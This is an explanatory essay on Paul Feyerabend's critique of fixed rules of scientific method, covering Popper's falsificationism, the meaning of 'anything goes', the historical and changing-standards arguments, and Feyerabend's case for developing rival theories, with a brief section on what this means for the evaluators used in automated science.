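# Paul Feyerabend's case against fixed rules of scientific method, and its bearing on automated science

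## Popper, Feyerabend and the idea of a scientific method

Paul Feyerabend (1924–1994) was an Austrian philosopher of science who spent most of his career at the University of California, Berkeley. In his best-known book, *Against Method* (1975), he attacked the idea that science owes its success to a method, a fixed set of rules that every good scientist follows. He argued that for any rule a philosopher picks, the history of science contains an advance that came about only because a scientist broke it, and that the rule's defenders usually admire that advance. He called his view that every useful rule of method has exceptions epistemological anarchism. He was thinking mainly of the rules of Karl Popper (1902–1994), under whom he had studied in London and whose philosophy he had defended for years.

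### Why philosophers wanted rules

A methodological rule is a general instruction for proposing, testing, keeping or dropping theories, meant to apply in any field of research. One example is "Test a new theory where it is most likely to fail." An instruction for staining tissue samples is too specific to count.

Philosophers hoped that fixed rules of method would separate science from its imitations and give scientists grounds for choosing between rival theories without appealing to authority. The rules also had a practical appeal, because if one procedure lies behind the successes of physics, a psychologist has good reason to copy it. Feyerabend (1993) attacked this inference in *Against Method*. He wrote that the success of science is no argument for quantifying human behaviour unless the sciences share a procedure that produces success.

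Popper came to the problem as a student in Vienna. In *Science*, the text of a 1953 lecture, Popper (1957) recalled that in 1919 his friends there were excited by Einstein's theory of relativity, Marx's theory of history and the psychologies of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Popper worked for a time with Adler, and once told him about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the experience had now presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. He came to think the trouble with such theories was that every case fitted them. A man who pushes a child into the water to drown it would have counted as confirmation of both Freud's theory and Adler's, and so would a man who gives his life to save the child.

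Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so that stars near the sun's edge should seem to shift outward. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed that shift during the eclipse of 1919. If the photographs had shown no shift, they would have refuted the theory. Popper was impressed by this risk of refutation. He did not conclude that the theory was true, and few in his circle believed it was.

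### One counterexample against a thousand confirmations

This contrast rests on a point of logic that Popper (1959) worked out in detail in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the English version of a German book of 1934. Scientific laws are universal statements, about all swans or all planets, while observations concern single cases. However many white swans a naturalist has seen, it does not follow that all swans are white. A principle of induction that might close this gap, the premise that observed regularities continue, is itself universal. If it rests on experience, it needs a further principle to support it, and so on without end. In Popper's view, concluding only that a law is probable does not help, because that inference also needs a principle of its own.

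In the other direction the logic works. Suppose that a theory T implies an observation O:

- If T, then O. O does not occur. Therefore T is false.
- If T, then O. O occurs. Therefore T is true.

The first argument is valid and is known as *modus tollens*. The second is a fallacy, since some other theory may also imply O. Popper built his view of science on this asymmetry. He held that scientists should make bold conjectures that rule out a great deal, deduce predictions from them, try hard to show that the predictions are wrong, and drop the conjectures that fail. He called a theory that survives "corroborated", meaning that it has passed its tests so far, and refused to call it proved or even probable. The view that theories must be testable, and that scientists should give them up when they fail, is called falsificationism.

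Popper's account of scientific method belongs to a wider philosophy, critical rationalism, according to which nobody can prove any belief and everyone should hold all beliefs open to criticism. He equated being rational with being critical, and thought that anyone who proposes a solution to a problem should try as hard as possible to overthrow it. He held that there is no logical method of having new ideas, and his rules apply only once someone has put an idea forward.

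Popper acknowledged, however, that logic alone does not force anyone to give up a theory. A scientist who meets an awkward result can call the experiment unreliable, or predict that the discrepancy will vanish as understanding improves; defenders of Newton used both replies against Einstein. The scientist can also quietly change a definition or add an ad hoc hypothesis, an assumption whose only purpose is to save the theory from the failed prediction. None of these moves is a logical error. Popper concluded that no one can conclusively disprove a theory, and that the difference between science and dogma must therefore lie in how people treat their theories, which is why he needed rules of method.

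### Popper's rules

Popper compared the rules of scientific method to the rules of chess, since both define a game. A person who declares that a statement is finally verified and needs no more tests "retires from the game". Popper's supreme rule is that the other rules of scientific procedure must not protect any statement against falsification.

The other rules follow from it, though Popper did not claim that the derivation was strictly logical. Scientists should seek severe tests, and count a result as confirmation only if they would have expected the opposite without the theory. They should prefer theories with more content, by which Popper meant theories that rule out more. "It will rain here tomorrow" rules out a dry day, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" rules out nothing and so gives no information about the weather.

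The rule against ad hoc rescues permits added assumptions that make a theory easier to test and rejects those that make it harder. Popper's example of a bad one came from physics. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the earth's motion on the speed of light and failed to find it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz then suggested that moving bodies shrink along their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. In 1934 Popper wrote that this hypothesis had no testable consequences and merely restored agreement with the experiment. He withdrew the charge in a later note, because the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum had shown in 1959 that the hypothesis was testable. It was still less testable than Einstein's theory. Popper had misjudged his main example for a quarter of a century, which suggests that the rule is hard to apply.

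Popper did not want scientists to abandon a theory at the first bad result either. Logically, one counterexample is enough to refute a theory, but scientists need good reason to accept the counterexample. Popper held that they should treat a theory as falsified only when they have found a reproducible effect that contradicts it. In the 1920s the physicist Dayton Miller reported a result that conflicted with Michelson's, but later experiments did not support it, and physicists attributed it to some unknown error. Popper thought that they had handled the matter properly. He also held that once a hypothesis has withstood tests, scientists may not drop it without a good reason, such as a falsified consequence or a more testable replacement.

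Popper meant all these rules as norms, not descriptions of what scientists do. He held that scientists should attack their own solutions, but remarked, "Few of us, unfortunately, practise this precept". He rejected the idea that studying scientists' behaviour could settle questions of method, since the investigator must first decide whom to call a scientist. He offered his rules as proposals and defended them by their fruitfulness, and he admitted that the choice of an aim for science goes beyond rational argument. The philosopher Howard Sankey sees this as a weakness, because Popper meant his conventions to bind scientists but may have left them no rational way to choose the aims that the conventions serve.

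Popper's rules are norms, so a historian who shows that Galileo broke one of them has not refuted Popper. A critic has to show that obeying the rule would have made things worse, and Feyerabend later used history to try to show this. He claimed that violations of the rules are "necessary for progress", and that any rule would have harmed some developments that its own supporters praise. Popper had asked his readers to judge his proposals by their consequences, so he could not easily dismiss this kind of evidence as irrelevant.

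### From supporter to critic

Popper's standing made him a natural target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* counts distinguished scientists among his admirers, including the cosmologist Hermann Bondi, who held that science is nothing more than its method and that Popper had said all there is to say about that method.

Feyerabend met Popper in August 1948 at Alpbach, a summer school in the Austrian mountains. He was twenty-four, a former army officer lamed by a bullet in the spine, and had returned to Vienna after a year studying singing and stage management in Weimar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, the chief source for what follows, he was then "a raving positivist", convinced that anything neither empirical nor logical was nonsense. He liked Popper at once, as much for his cheek towards the German professors as for his ideas,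 which Feyerabend did not find especially new.

Feyerabend finished a doctorate in 1951 on the observation reports used to test theories. According to Ian Hacking's *Introduction to the Fourth Edition* of *Against Method*, he had arranged to study under Ludwig Wittgenstein at Cambridge, and went to Popper at the London School of Economics in 1952 only because Wittgenstein had died. Popper used to open his lectures there by announcing that science has no method. Feyerabend liked to say that Popper began to go wrong when he then set one out.

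Still, Feyerabend later said that he "fell for it". He applied falsificationism in his papers and lectures, and translated Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* into German. But he turned down a post as Popper's assistant in 1953, and he was never an orthodox follower. *Paul Karl Feyerabend*, an entry in The Philosophy of Science: An Encyclopedia, notes that he thought it rational to keep working on a theory despite results that count against it. He also favoured theoretical pluralism, the policy of developing several incompatible theories of the same subject at once. As late as 1960, in a review of a book by the physicist David Bohm, he wrote that he preferred Popper's methodology to Bohm's.

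Two years later, Feyerabend criticised falsificationism in print in the paper "Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism". He argued that Popper's tests work only for theories whose predictions scientists can compare, and that in the largest scientific changes, the terms of the old and new theories differ so much in meaning that logic alone cannot compare the theories. He called such theories incommensurable. He still considered himself a critical rationalist at this point, and was applying Popper's demand for criticism to Popper's own account of testing.

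Feyerabend broke with Popper's methodology in December 1967, when he stood in a corridor at the London School of Economics, heard his friend Imre Lakatos teaching it to students, and realised that he was no longer a Popperian. He flew home and wrote two letters dated 17 December, one to Lakatos and one to John Watkins, another member of Popper's circle. In them he extended his complaint from one methodological rule to all, writing that falsification and every other rule have a limited range of validity. He also named his new position "Against Method", after Susan Sontag's *Against Interpretation*.

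This account is a little too simple. In 1978 Feyerabend credited the change to a 1965 discussion in Hamburg, where the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker described how quantum mechanics had grown out of particular research problems. Feyerabend's own general objections suddenly seemed to him a hindrance. Eric Oberheim, who has studied this period for years, calls the transition complex and sees Bohm's influence in it. Feyerabend's letters are still the firmest evidence of when he broke with the school, because he wrote them at the time, while his recollections came later and he enjoyed telling a good story.

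### Half of a debate

*Against Method* began as one side of an argument between friends. Lakatos, who took over Popper's chair in 1969, believed that a revised set of rules could meet the objections. Feyerabend recalled that Lakatos cornered him at a party in 1970 and proposed a joint book, to be called *For and Against Method*, in which Feyerabend would write down his strange ideas and Lakatos would reply. Feyerabend finished his part in 1972 and sent it to London, where it went missing until Lakatos set Interpol to find it. In February 1974, a few weeks after Feyerabend had revised the recovered manuscript, Lakatos died without having written his reply. Feyerabend published his half alone in 1975.

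Motterlini (2013), who edited the two men's papers, quotes Feyerabend's description of *Against Method* as a long personal letter to Lakatos, in which he wrote each "wicked phrase" expecting a more wicked answer. Popper takes up more room in the book than Feyerabend thought he deserved, because Lakatos admired him, and even the word "anarchist" began as Lakatos's joke. Feyerabend later admitted that he had assembled the text from papers up to twenty years old and replaced moderate passages with outrageous ones. The book's arguments are therefore a better guide than its slogans to what he was prepared to defend.

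Feyerabend also revised *Against Method* twice. The 1975 edition had a long chapter on Lakatos. In 1988 he cut that chapter, brought in parts of his *Science in a Free Society* (1978) and added a chapter on the trial of Galileo. For the third edition, in 1993, he rewrote the chapter on the place of science in society and dropped the final chapter of the 1988 edition. Hacking, who wrote the introduction to a reprint of the 1993 text, doubts that the 1988 revisions were improvements.

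### Why automated science revives the question

Feyerabend wrote about human research, so any application of his argument to machines is an inference. But the dispute over method has practical consequences for automated science, in which machines carry out steps such as choosing hypotheses, designing experiments or judging results. A physicist can do excellent work without stating what makes it excellent, and can change her mind about that halfway through, but someone building a research machine has to decide in advance what will count as a good result. That decision is built into an evaluator, the part of the system that scores candidate results, which may be a proof checker, a benchmark or a second model acting as reviewer. Feyerabend denied that there are any procedures "detached from particular research situations and whose presence guarantees success". If he was right, a builder who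 fixes one standard for every problem should expect the machine eventually to discard a result the builder would have wanted.

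## What "anything goes" means

The slogan "anything goes" first appeared in print in 1970, in a paper that Hacking identifies as "Consolations for the Specialist". Feyerabend used it again at the end of the first chapter of *Against Method*, as the one principle a person could defend in all circumstances. Bschir and Shaw, in *Interpreting Feyerabend*, note that his detractors often refer to his thought indirectly, through the slogan. The thesis he argued for is narrower, and he stated it carefully in *Against Method* a few pages before the slogan.

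### The thesis

Feyerabend wrote that for any rule, however fundamental it seems, there are always circumstances in which it is "advisable not only to ignore the rule, but to adopt its opposite". He said it can be right, for example, to defend an ad hoc hypothesis or one that contradicts accepted experimental results, to prefer a theory with less content than a rival that already fits the evidence, or to work with a theory that contradicts itself.

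Feyerabend claimed that for any rule of scientific method, there is some situation in which breaking it advances research. He did not claim that scientists should ever break every rule at once, or that they should break any given rule most of the time. Similarly, a driver may believe that for each traffic rule, some emergency would justify breaking it, and still routinely stop at red lights.

The thesis also concerns only rules that give guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the book as concluding that there are no "useful and exceptionless" rules of method. Without the word "useful", the claim would be false, because the rule "Do whatever advances your research" has no exceptions, though it gives a scientist no help.

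Feyerabend declined to define progress, and claimed that breaking rules helps to achieve it in whatever sense the reader chooses. An empiricist may take progress to mean a move to theories whose basic assumptions scientists can test directly. Einstein, in Feyerabend's account, valued unity and harmony in general relativity, perhaps even if it meant somewhat less agreement with the data. Leaving the term open protects Feyerabend from the charge that he assumed his own idea of success without saying so, but it also gives him more to prove, because he has to argue against each rule under each measure of progress.

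In an introduction written for Chinese readers, included in the 1993 edition, Feyerabend made the broader claim that "the events, procedures and results that constitute the sciences have no common structure". He explained that no element is both present in every scientific investigation and absent elsewhere. Even if all scientists check their calculations, this does not refute him, because accountants do so too. The lack of a common structure also would not show that every rule has exceptions, because "check your calculations" could help everywhere without being peculiar to science.

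He concluded from this broader thesis that nobody can say physicists found the structure of the atomic nucleus because they followed procedures A, B and C, if those procedures can be understood without knowing how nuclear physicists used them. Historians can often explain a particular discovery, such as the structure of DNA, but the explanation will not apply to every other discovery. He used quantification as an example. In celestial mechanics, perhaps the most quantitative science, numerical methods had difficulty determining whether the planetary system is stable, and researchers replaced them with qualitative methods from topology.

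Feyerabend denies that any such detachable procedure "guarantees success", a claim that is easier to defend than it sounds. Popper never promised a guarantee, and Feyerabend's wording allows for a procedure that raises the odds of success across most of science without ensuring it anywhere.

### Three misreadings

Some reviewers thought Feyerabend believed that science has no rules or should give them up. He called this position "naive anarchism" and rejected it. He agreed with the naive anarchist that all rules have limits, but not that this makes them worthless. He compared reason to a map, which a traveller uses to find the way and corrects while walking. A traveller who follows the map no matter what will soon be in trouble, but having a map is still better than going without one.

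Feyerabend also rejected the more cautious proposal of writing exceptions into the rules, such as replacing "Avoid ad hoc hypotheses" with "Avoid ad hoc hypotheses unless the theory is young and promising". He thought these conditional rules have limits too. He was happy for scientists to use them alongside the general ones, as long as nobody mistook the longer list for a complete account of rationality.

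As Hacking puts it, Feyerabend meant that lots of ways of getting on "go", including the many different methods of the sciences. Another misreading of the slogan is that all methods are equally good. Trubody (2025), in *Find Men*, says that it then seems to put prayer and the reading of tea leaves on a level with experiment, and cites the philosopher Michael Devitt's complaint that the line between science and non-science loses its meaning. One of Feyerabend's examples is a 1943 experiment in which the biologists Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück asked whether bacteria become resistant to a virus by adapting to it or through mutations that occur regardless of it. If the bacteria adapted, the number of survivors should vary little from one culture to the next. If they mutated beforehand, a few cultures should contain enormous numbers of survivors. The experiment settled the matter in favour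 of mutation, and Luria wanted research to stick to questions that permit such clear-cut answers. Another example is Einstein's first paper on cosmology, which was purely theoretical and didn't contain a single astronomical constant. Feyerabend thought that both approaches had succeeded in their own areas. That is a reason to doubt that either is right for all of science, but it doesn't suggest that any method would have served Luria equally well.

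Still, readers had some basis for finding a claim of equality in the book. In a chapter on reason and practice, Feyerabend wrote that traditions are neither good nor bad, and that "objectively speaking" there is not much to choose between humanitarianism and anti-Semitism. He meant that people can judge a tradition only from within some tradition, and he was discussing whole ways of life rather than how to test a scientific hypothesis. In the preface to the third edition, he denied being a relativist who thinks truths hold only for particular groups, but he kept the chapter in the book.

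Finally, many critics took "anything goes" for a new rule that scientists should obey. Feyerabend had tried to prevent this in his second chapter, where he wrote that he did not intend to replace one set of general rules with another. In the 1987 preface he added that the slogan was "the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who takes a closer look at history", not a principle of his own. The rationalist wants one principle that fits every episode he admires, but each serious candidate would have forbidden something he values. He is left with "anything goes", which is safe only because it forbids nothing, just as Popper's forecast of rain or no rain is safe because it excludes no weather.

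The gloss does not fit the original passage perfectly. In the first chapter, Feyerabend calls the slogan a principle that "can be defended under all circumstances", and he does not sound terrified. Hacking adds that Feyerabend would sometimes argue "not in terror but with delight" that Lakatos's rules also amounted to "anything goes". Feyerabend was being ironic, but he left readers to notice it themselves.

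### The argument from history

Feyerabend supported the thesis with two arguments. The one that fills most of the book draws on historical cases, and has four premises:

1. Certain episodes, among them the invention of atomism in antiquity, the Copernican revolution and the emergence of the wave theory of light, were advances, and the defenders of method agree that they were.
2. In each episode some thinkers broke a rule that these defenders support, either on purpose or without meaning to.
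3. The advance happened only because they broke it.
4. Similar episodes exist for any other rule that a philosopher might propose.

Because of the third premise, philosophers cannot answer Feyerabend the way they often answer historians. When a historian describes some bizarre move by a great scientist, a philosopher can reply that scientists are not always rational. Lloyd, in *The Anachronistic Anarchist*, points out that this reply fails against Feyerabend because he was making a claim about what science needs. On this account, if Copernicus's followers had been "rational" in the philosopher's sense, the philosopher would have lost an advance that he prizes.

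A defender of fixed rules can attack the first premise by denying that the scientists deserve praise. He can say that Galileo, for instance, was reckless and lucky, and that a good scientist would have waited for better evidence. This position is consistent, but a rule that forbids the methods behind science's successes cannot help anyone explain or repeat them.

The third premise is harder to support, because historical records show what scientists did, not what would have happened if they had followed the rules. Feyerabend met this difficulty in one of his favourite examples, Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. He asked whether physicists could have discovered its importance for the theory of heat without a rival theory to guide them, answered "we do not know", and offered a guess. The same doubt applies to his other cases. When a scientist breaks a rule and succeeds,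 the breach may have helped, made no difference, or done harm that other strengths outweighed. To establish the premise, a historian has to show in detail what the rule would have required at the time and what the scientist would have lost by following it.

Critics may also object that Feyerabend picked cases that suited his argument. This does not matter for any single rule, because the claim that following a given rule always serves research best is universal, and one genuine exception refutes it. Popper applied the same logic to scientific laws. The selection would be a serious fault if Feyerabend had claimed that breaking rules usually helps research. To support that claim, he would have had to count the failures too, including ad hoc changes that did not save a theory and forgotten theories that broke the rules, and he did not do so.

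Selection does become a problem at the fourth premise. Feyerabend generalized from the rules he examined to all rules, but the failure of those rules does not show that the next one will fail. Popper thought nobody could justify this kind of induction. Feyerabend partly conceded the point, writing that historical support does not establish the thesis but "makes it plausible", and that the way he reached it indicates how critics might undermine the next general statement about science.

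The thesis is also hard to refute. If a critic produces a rule with no known exception, a follower of Feyerabend can reply that the exception is still to come or is in an episode that historians have yet to study. By Popper's standard, that makes the thesis untestable. It works better as a challenge in which the critic proposes a rule and the historian looks for exceptions. Feyerabend's success then depends on how well his individual cases hold up.

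### The argument from changing standards

Feyerabend's other argument gives a reason to expect exceptions even to rules that no historian has examined. It begins with the idea that a standard makes sense only in a certain kind of world. One example is Popper's preference for theories with more content, which Feyerabend connected with the voyages of discovery. When Europeans learned of continents and climates missing from ancient accounts, they conjectured that there might be an "America of Knowledge" as well, and the demand that theories go beyond existing knowledge became very plausible. This demand suits an infinitely rich world. In a finite world made of a few basic qualities, scientists would eventually describe everything, and the demand for more content would become pointless.

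Nobody knows in advance whether the world is finite, so scientists have to find out through research. If it is finite, Feyerabend argued, then to discover this they would need a well-developed theory of a finite world, one that deliberately stays within a given set of properties. But anyone who strictly applies the demand for more content will reject such a theory as soon as it is proposed. The standard would then survive because its followers had rejected the research that could reveal its flaws. Feyerabend concluded that scientists can check popular standards "only by research that violates them".

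Feyerabend applied the same reasoning to two rules that look safer. The rule that theories must agree with observation rests on the assumption that the senses give an undistorted picture of the world. Scientists discover sensory distortions by developing theories that conflict with observation and finding that these theories do well in other respects. The rule against contradiction rests on the assumption that the world itself is not paradoxical. Logicians object that a contradiction implies every statement, so a theory containing one would be worthless. Feyerabend answered that this holds only in rather simple systems of logic. He added that scientists who tolerate a contradiction can change the rules of derivation so that it no longer implies every statement, just as a physicist who changes one part of relativity theory has to adjust other parts.

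This argument fills a gap in the historical one. It also avoids guesswork about what Galileo's contemporaries would have done, because it depends on the relation between a standard and its assumptions. But it has its own weaknesses, and one is the word "only". A few paragraphs before he used it, Feyerabend had allowed that researchers sometimes find a theory's shortcomings by examining its mathematics or its predictive success, and that they can then discard any standard they had drawn from the theory. Physicists could therefore lose faith in a standard based on relativity without anyone having violated it. Violating a standard is thus not the only way to test it, though it is probably the best way when the standard has become so familiar that people no longer notice its defects.

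A deeper problem is that the argument does not fully support the thesis. It gives grounds for thinking that any standard may rest on a false assumption, but not that every standard does. If the assumption behind a rule is true everywhere, the rule may have no exceptions, though nobody could be sure of that in advance. The argument establishes only that scientists are never entitled to treat a rule as beyond revision.

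Kilian (2024), in *What is Epistemological Anarchism?*, calls this position methodological fallibilism. On Kilian's reading, Feyerabend extended Popper's view that scientific knowledge is provisional to the methods for acquiring it. This version of the position does not require a known exception to every rule, and it is the one the two arguments best support.

### Breaking a rule without hindsight

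Feyerabend offers little help to a scientist who accepts his argument and must decide whether to break a particular rule. He compared scientists to architects, whom people can judge only after seeing whether their buildings stand up or fall down. He judged his hero Galileo in hindsight too, writing that we can say "today" that Galileo was on the right track because his stubborn pursuit of an apparently silly cosmology has by now produced the material needed to defend it.

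Critics repeatedly asked Feyerabend how anyone would evaluate research that discards the usual standards. He replied that the question makes as little sense as asking which measuring instruments will work in an unexplored region of the universe. To find out, people have to enter the region or start guessing about it. The comparison is partly fair, since explorers do improvise instruments. But they also check new instruments against old ones wherever both work, and they can usually tell a broken instrument from a surprising reading. Feyerabend did not say what would provide such a check when the standards themselves are in question.

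Feyerabend's two arguments are in tension. The historical argument appeals to episodes that defenders of a rule already admire, so it needs a fairly stable judgement about what counts as progress. According to the argument from changing standards, such judgements shift as research goes on. If breaking a rule leads scientists to adopt new standards, the breach's success by those standards is weak evidence that it was progress. Feyerabend's case is strongest where a breach also turned out well by the old standards, for example where a theory that at first clashed with the observations later predicted them better than its rival did.

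Hindsight also complicates the word "advisable" in his thesis, because advice is for people who do not yet know the outcome. If the value of a breach becomes clear only afterwards, a scientist may have been fortunate to break a rule even though telling her to break it would have been poor advice at the time. Advice to a community is still possible, because a community can leave room for some breaches without knowing which will succeed. Feyerabend came close to this when he wrote that even a "law-and-order science" succeeds only if its members are occasionally allowed anarchistic moves. A university department can act on that suggestion by tolerating one or two colleagues whose methods the others dislike.

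### Does the thesis refute itself?

On the plainest reading of Feyerabend, the claim that every methodological rule has exceptions does not refute itself. The objection is that the claim is itself a rule, so it must have exceptions too, which means that some rule has none. But the claim doesn't tell scientists what to do, so it isn't a methodological rule, just as "Every law in this country has a loophole" is not one of the country's laws.

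The problem returns with the 1993 wording, in which Feyerabend extended his claim to "any general statement about the sciences". His own thesis is such a statement, so it implies that it does more damage than good in some circumstances. But a true statement can do damage. An instructor who tells new students on their first day that every laboratory safety rule has exceptions may be right and still cause an accident. The thesis therefore doesn't contradict itself, though it does imply that people should sometimes ignore it.

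Feyerabend made that admission himself. He wrote in the book's introduction that a time may come when it will be wise to defend the rules of reason "to the exclusion of everything else", although he did not think he was living in such a time. Kilian quotes a similar remark in which Feyerabend described anarchism as "a medicine, not as a final philosophy". But Feyerabend gave no test for when to stop the medicine, so the difficulty about foresight arises again.

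Another version of the objection is that Feyerabend used evidence and argument to attack the authority of reason, and so seems to have relied on what he attacked. He answered by comparing the anarchist to an undercover agent who joins in "the game of Reason" to weaken its authority from within. This technique is a *reductio ad absurdum*, in which a speaker adopts an opponent's premises to derive something the opponent cannot accept. The rationalist believes that progress requires rules without exceptions and that certain famous episodes were progress. Feyerabend added the historical finding that those episodes broke the rules, so the rationalist cannot hold both beliefs. Feyerabend did not have to believe either premise himself.

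This defence works, but it limits what Feyerabend's argument can establish. A reductio shows that a set of beliefs cannot all be true, but not which of them to give up. The rationalist can keep his rules and still admire the same scientists if he drops the demand that the rules hold without exception. An argument that rests only on an opponent's premises also gives no independent reason for any positive recommendation, and *Against Method* contains several. For example, Feyerabend advised scientists, apparently sincerely, to develop theories that contradict the accepted ones.

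### Irony, retreat or pluralism

Scholars disagree about how much of his earlier philosophy Feyerabend kept after adopting the slogan. Trubody reports that the philosopher Gonzalo Munévar reads the whole of *Against Method* as a reductio of the belief in a universal method. Trubody defends a similar reading, and thinks that critics have mistaken Feyerabend's remarks about science for instructions on how to do it. He quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who wrote that Feyerabend "is opposed to all systems of rules and constraints in science". The passages on naive anarchism contradict that description. Trubody also cites Oberheim's list of six sources of misreading, which include reliance on second-hand accounts and Feyerabend's fondness for hyperbole and provocation.

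But Trubody separates talking about science from giving instructions for it too sharply. Lloyd describes Feyerabend's views on method as "explicitly and adamantly normative", and the text supports this. Feyerabend wrote that a scientist who wants his views to have as much empirical content as possible "must adopt a pluralistic methodology". This is plainly advice, though only for scientists who share that aim. Irony explains the slogan well, but not the long, serious chapters on the uses of rival theories.

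John Preston, who published a book on Feyerabend in 1997, sees a sharper break. According to Brown and Kidd's summary of his account in *Introduction* (2016), the opening essay of a journal issue on Feyerabend, Feyerabend was a Popperian who defended a pluralist methodology for science until about 1970, and an anarchist, a relativist and a postmodernist from *Against Method* onward. On this view, "anything goes" belongs to a period in which he had given up telling scientists how to proceed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports part of this account, since it reports that he decided in December 1967 to abandon the search for a positive, normative model of how people acquire knowledge.

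Oberheim finds very little change in Feyerabend's basic commitments. On his account, as Brown and Kidd report it, Feyerabend was a pluralist and opposed dogma throughout his career, and his apparent conversions were shifts of attention or a deeper understanding of what pluralism involves. There is good textual evidence for this. In a 1965 paper, two years before his break with Popper's school, Feyerabend described knowledge as an "ever increasing ocean" of alternatives, each of which forces the others to be worked out in more detail. Almost the same sentence appears in *Against Method*. It could be left over from the earlier papers he used in the book, but he kept it through both later revisions.

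Brown and Kidd take a middle course and treat the 1975 edition as a transitional work. Tsou, in *Feyerabend's Realism and Expansion of Pluralism in the 1970s*, places the change earlier, around 1970, and describes it as a widening of Feyerabend's pluralism. Before 1966, on Tsou's account, Feyerabend valued myths and metaphysical systems because scientists could use them to criticise accepted theories, but he thought they had no meaningful content of their own. He then stopped believing that testability distinguishes science from everything else, and read John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, a defence of individual freedom and diversity of opinion. After that he argued for a plurality of views in society as well as within science. If Tsou is right, part of the confusion over the slogan arose because Feyerabend was defending two claims under one name, a modest one about rules of research and a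 much more contentious one about the standing of science among other traditions.

Some recent work assumes that Feyerabend was still giving advice and that his pluralism can guide decisions. Shaw, in *A Pluralism Worth Having*, asks what that pluralism implies for how funders distribute research money and for the role of peer review in judging which proposals are likely to succeed.

The third edition fits Oberheim's and Tsou's readings better than Preston's. Feyerabend had given up Popper's kind of normative philosophy, in which a philosopher lays down rules for all of science, but he still recommended rival theories and warned against treating any standard as final. In the 1992 preface he called the book's main ideas "rather trivial" when expressed in suitable terms, and said that he preferred paradoxes because nothing dulls the mind like familiar words and slogans.

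## Why rival theories are needed to find an accepted theory's faults

Feyerabend's advice to develop rival theories rests on an argument he first published in 1962 and reused in *Against Method*. He claimed that some evidence against an accepted theory stays hidden until scientists work on a theory that contradicts it. If he was right, a community with only one theory could test it honestly for decades without finding its faults.

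### The consistency condition

Feyerabend's argument starts from the seemingly prudent rule that a new theory should agree with the theories scientists already accept. He called this the consistency condition. A chemist who follows it will drop her new account of a reaction before testing it if she notices that the account conflicts with the accepted theory of heat.

Feyerabend pointed out that some of the most admired theories in physics fail the condition. According to Galileo's law of free fall, falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate. Newton's theory of gravity implies that the rate decreases slightly with height, because the earth's pull weakens. Over a hundred metres the difference is about three thousandths of one per cent, far too small for Galileo to have measured, but the two claims still contradict each other. Anyone who enforced the condition strictly would have had to reject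 Newton's theory to keep Galileo's law.

Feyerabend mainly objects that the consistency condition favours whichever theory came first. Suppose an accepted theory fits every observation so far, to within the accuracy of the instruments. A rival that differs from it only where nobody has looked, or by amounts too small to measure, fits the same observations, so the evidence gives no reason to prefer either. Scientists who follow the condition still reject the rival, and so treat the untested part of the accepted theory as if it were a test result. If the rival had come first, the condition would have protected it instead. The accepted theory's only advantage is "age and familiarity", and it may not be the better one.

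Feyerabend admitted that this does not yet show that anyone should spend time on rivals, and he fairly stated the opposing case, which is that ignoring them saves time. Switching theories takes a lot of work, since scientists have to learn new mathematics, recalculate familiar problems and rewrite textbooks, and they end up with a theory that fits the facts no better than the old one. On this view, they would do better to collect new facts, which will either support the accepted theory or show where it goes wrong.

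### Facts that one theory cannot reveal

That defence works only if scientists can find the relevant facts without the rival theories. Feyerabend called this assumption the autonomy principle, and said that almost every account of scientific testing relied on it without stating it. These accounts describe a scientist comparing a single theory with a set of facts that are "given" somehow. Feyerabend replied that some facts "cannot be unearthed except with the help of alternatives". If so, scientists who exclude rival theories miss some of the tests that their accepted theory might fail, and the theory looks better supported than it is.

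Feyerabend rejected the old advice, which he traced to Newton, that scientists should consider alternatives only after the accepted theory has run into trouble. If scientists need an alternative to see the trouble, those who wait for trouble first may never see it. He proposed that scientists should test sets of theories that overlap, fit the known facts and contradict one another.

Feyerabend uses the term "counterinduction" for proposing hypotheses that contradict well-supported theories or accepted observations. The argument about hidden facts concerns conflict with theories. Conflict with observations raises different problems, and his main example of it is Galileo.

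Feyerabend recommended two policies that put counterinduction into practice. Proliferation means inventing and developing rivals even while the accepted theory is doing well. Tenacity means keeping a theory that seems to be losing and trying to improve it. Proliferation needs some tenacity because a new theory rarely yields a precise prediction at once, and scientists who drop it at the first difficulty will never find out what they could have learned from it. Bschir (2024), in *Feyerabend's humanitarian pluralism and its relevance for science-based policy*, quotes a 1970 passage in which Feyerabend made this advice conditional, writing that scientists must be prepared to accept "a principle of proliferation" if they want to change their basic theories.

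Tenacity is harder to defend than proliferation, since it seems to have no limit. The philosopher Mary Hesse, reviewing one of Feyerabend's essays, asked why scientists should not then go back to Aristotle, or to Voodoo, for criticism of modern science. Feyerabend answered that they sometimes should. Astronomers after Aristotle and Ptolemy discarded the ancient Pythagorean view that the earth moves, but Copernicus revived it and used it against the theory that had replaced it. "No idea is ever examined in all its ramifications", Feyerabend wrote, so a theory's defeat is weaker evidence against it than scientists think. He imagined a scientist who tests the theory of evolution by working on an improved version of Genesis.

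This answers Hesse's suggestion that the past has nothing to offer, but not the worry about limited resources. A laboratory working on one abandoned idea cannot work on another at the same time, and there are far more abandoned ideas than laboratories. Copernicus's example shows that reviving an abandoned theory can succeed, but a funder would also want to know how often it does, and Feyerabend gave no estimate.

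### What Feyerabend took from Mill and Bohm

Feyerabend credited John Stuart Mill with describing how a community loses rival theories without anyone forbidding them. A new idea at first meets a hostile audience, so its supporters have to argue carefully. If it succeeds, it enters textbooks and examinations, and its doubtful points come to be treated as principles. The remaining critics have to state their objections in terms that presuppose what they are objecting to, so they seem to be quibbling. By then the theory has many achievements, but Feyerabend thought that any view that has been around for some time has achievements. Scientists would need a serious competitor to find out whether another theory would have achieved more, and they no longer have one.

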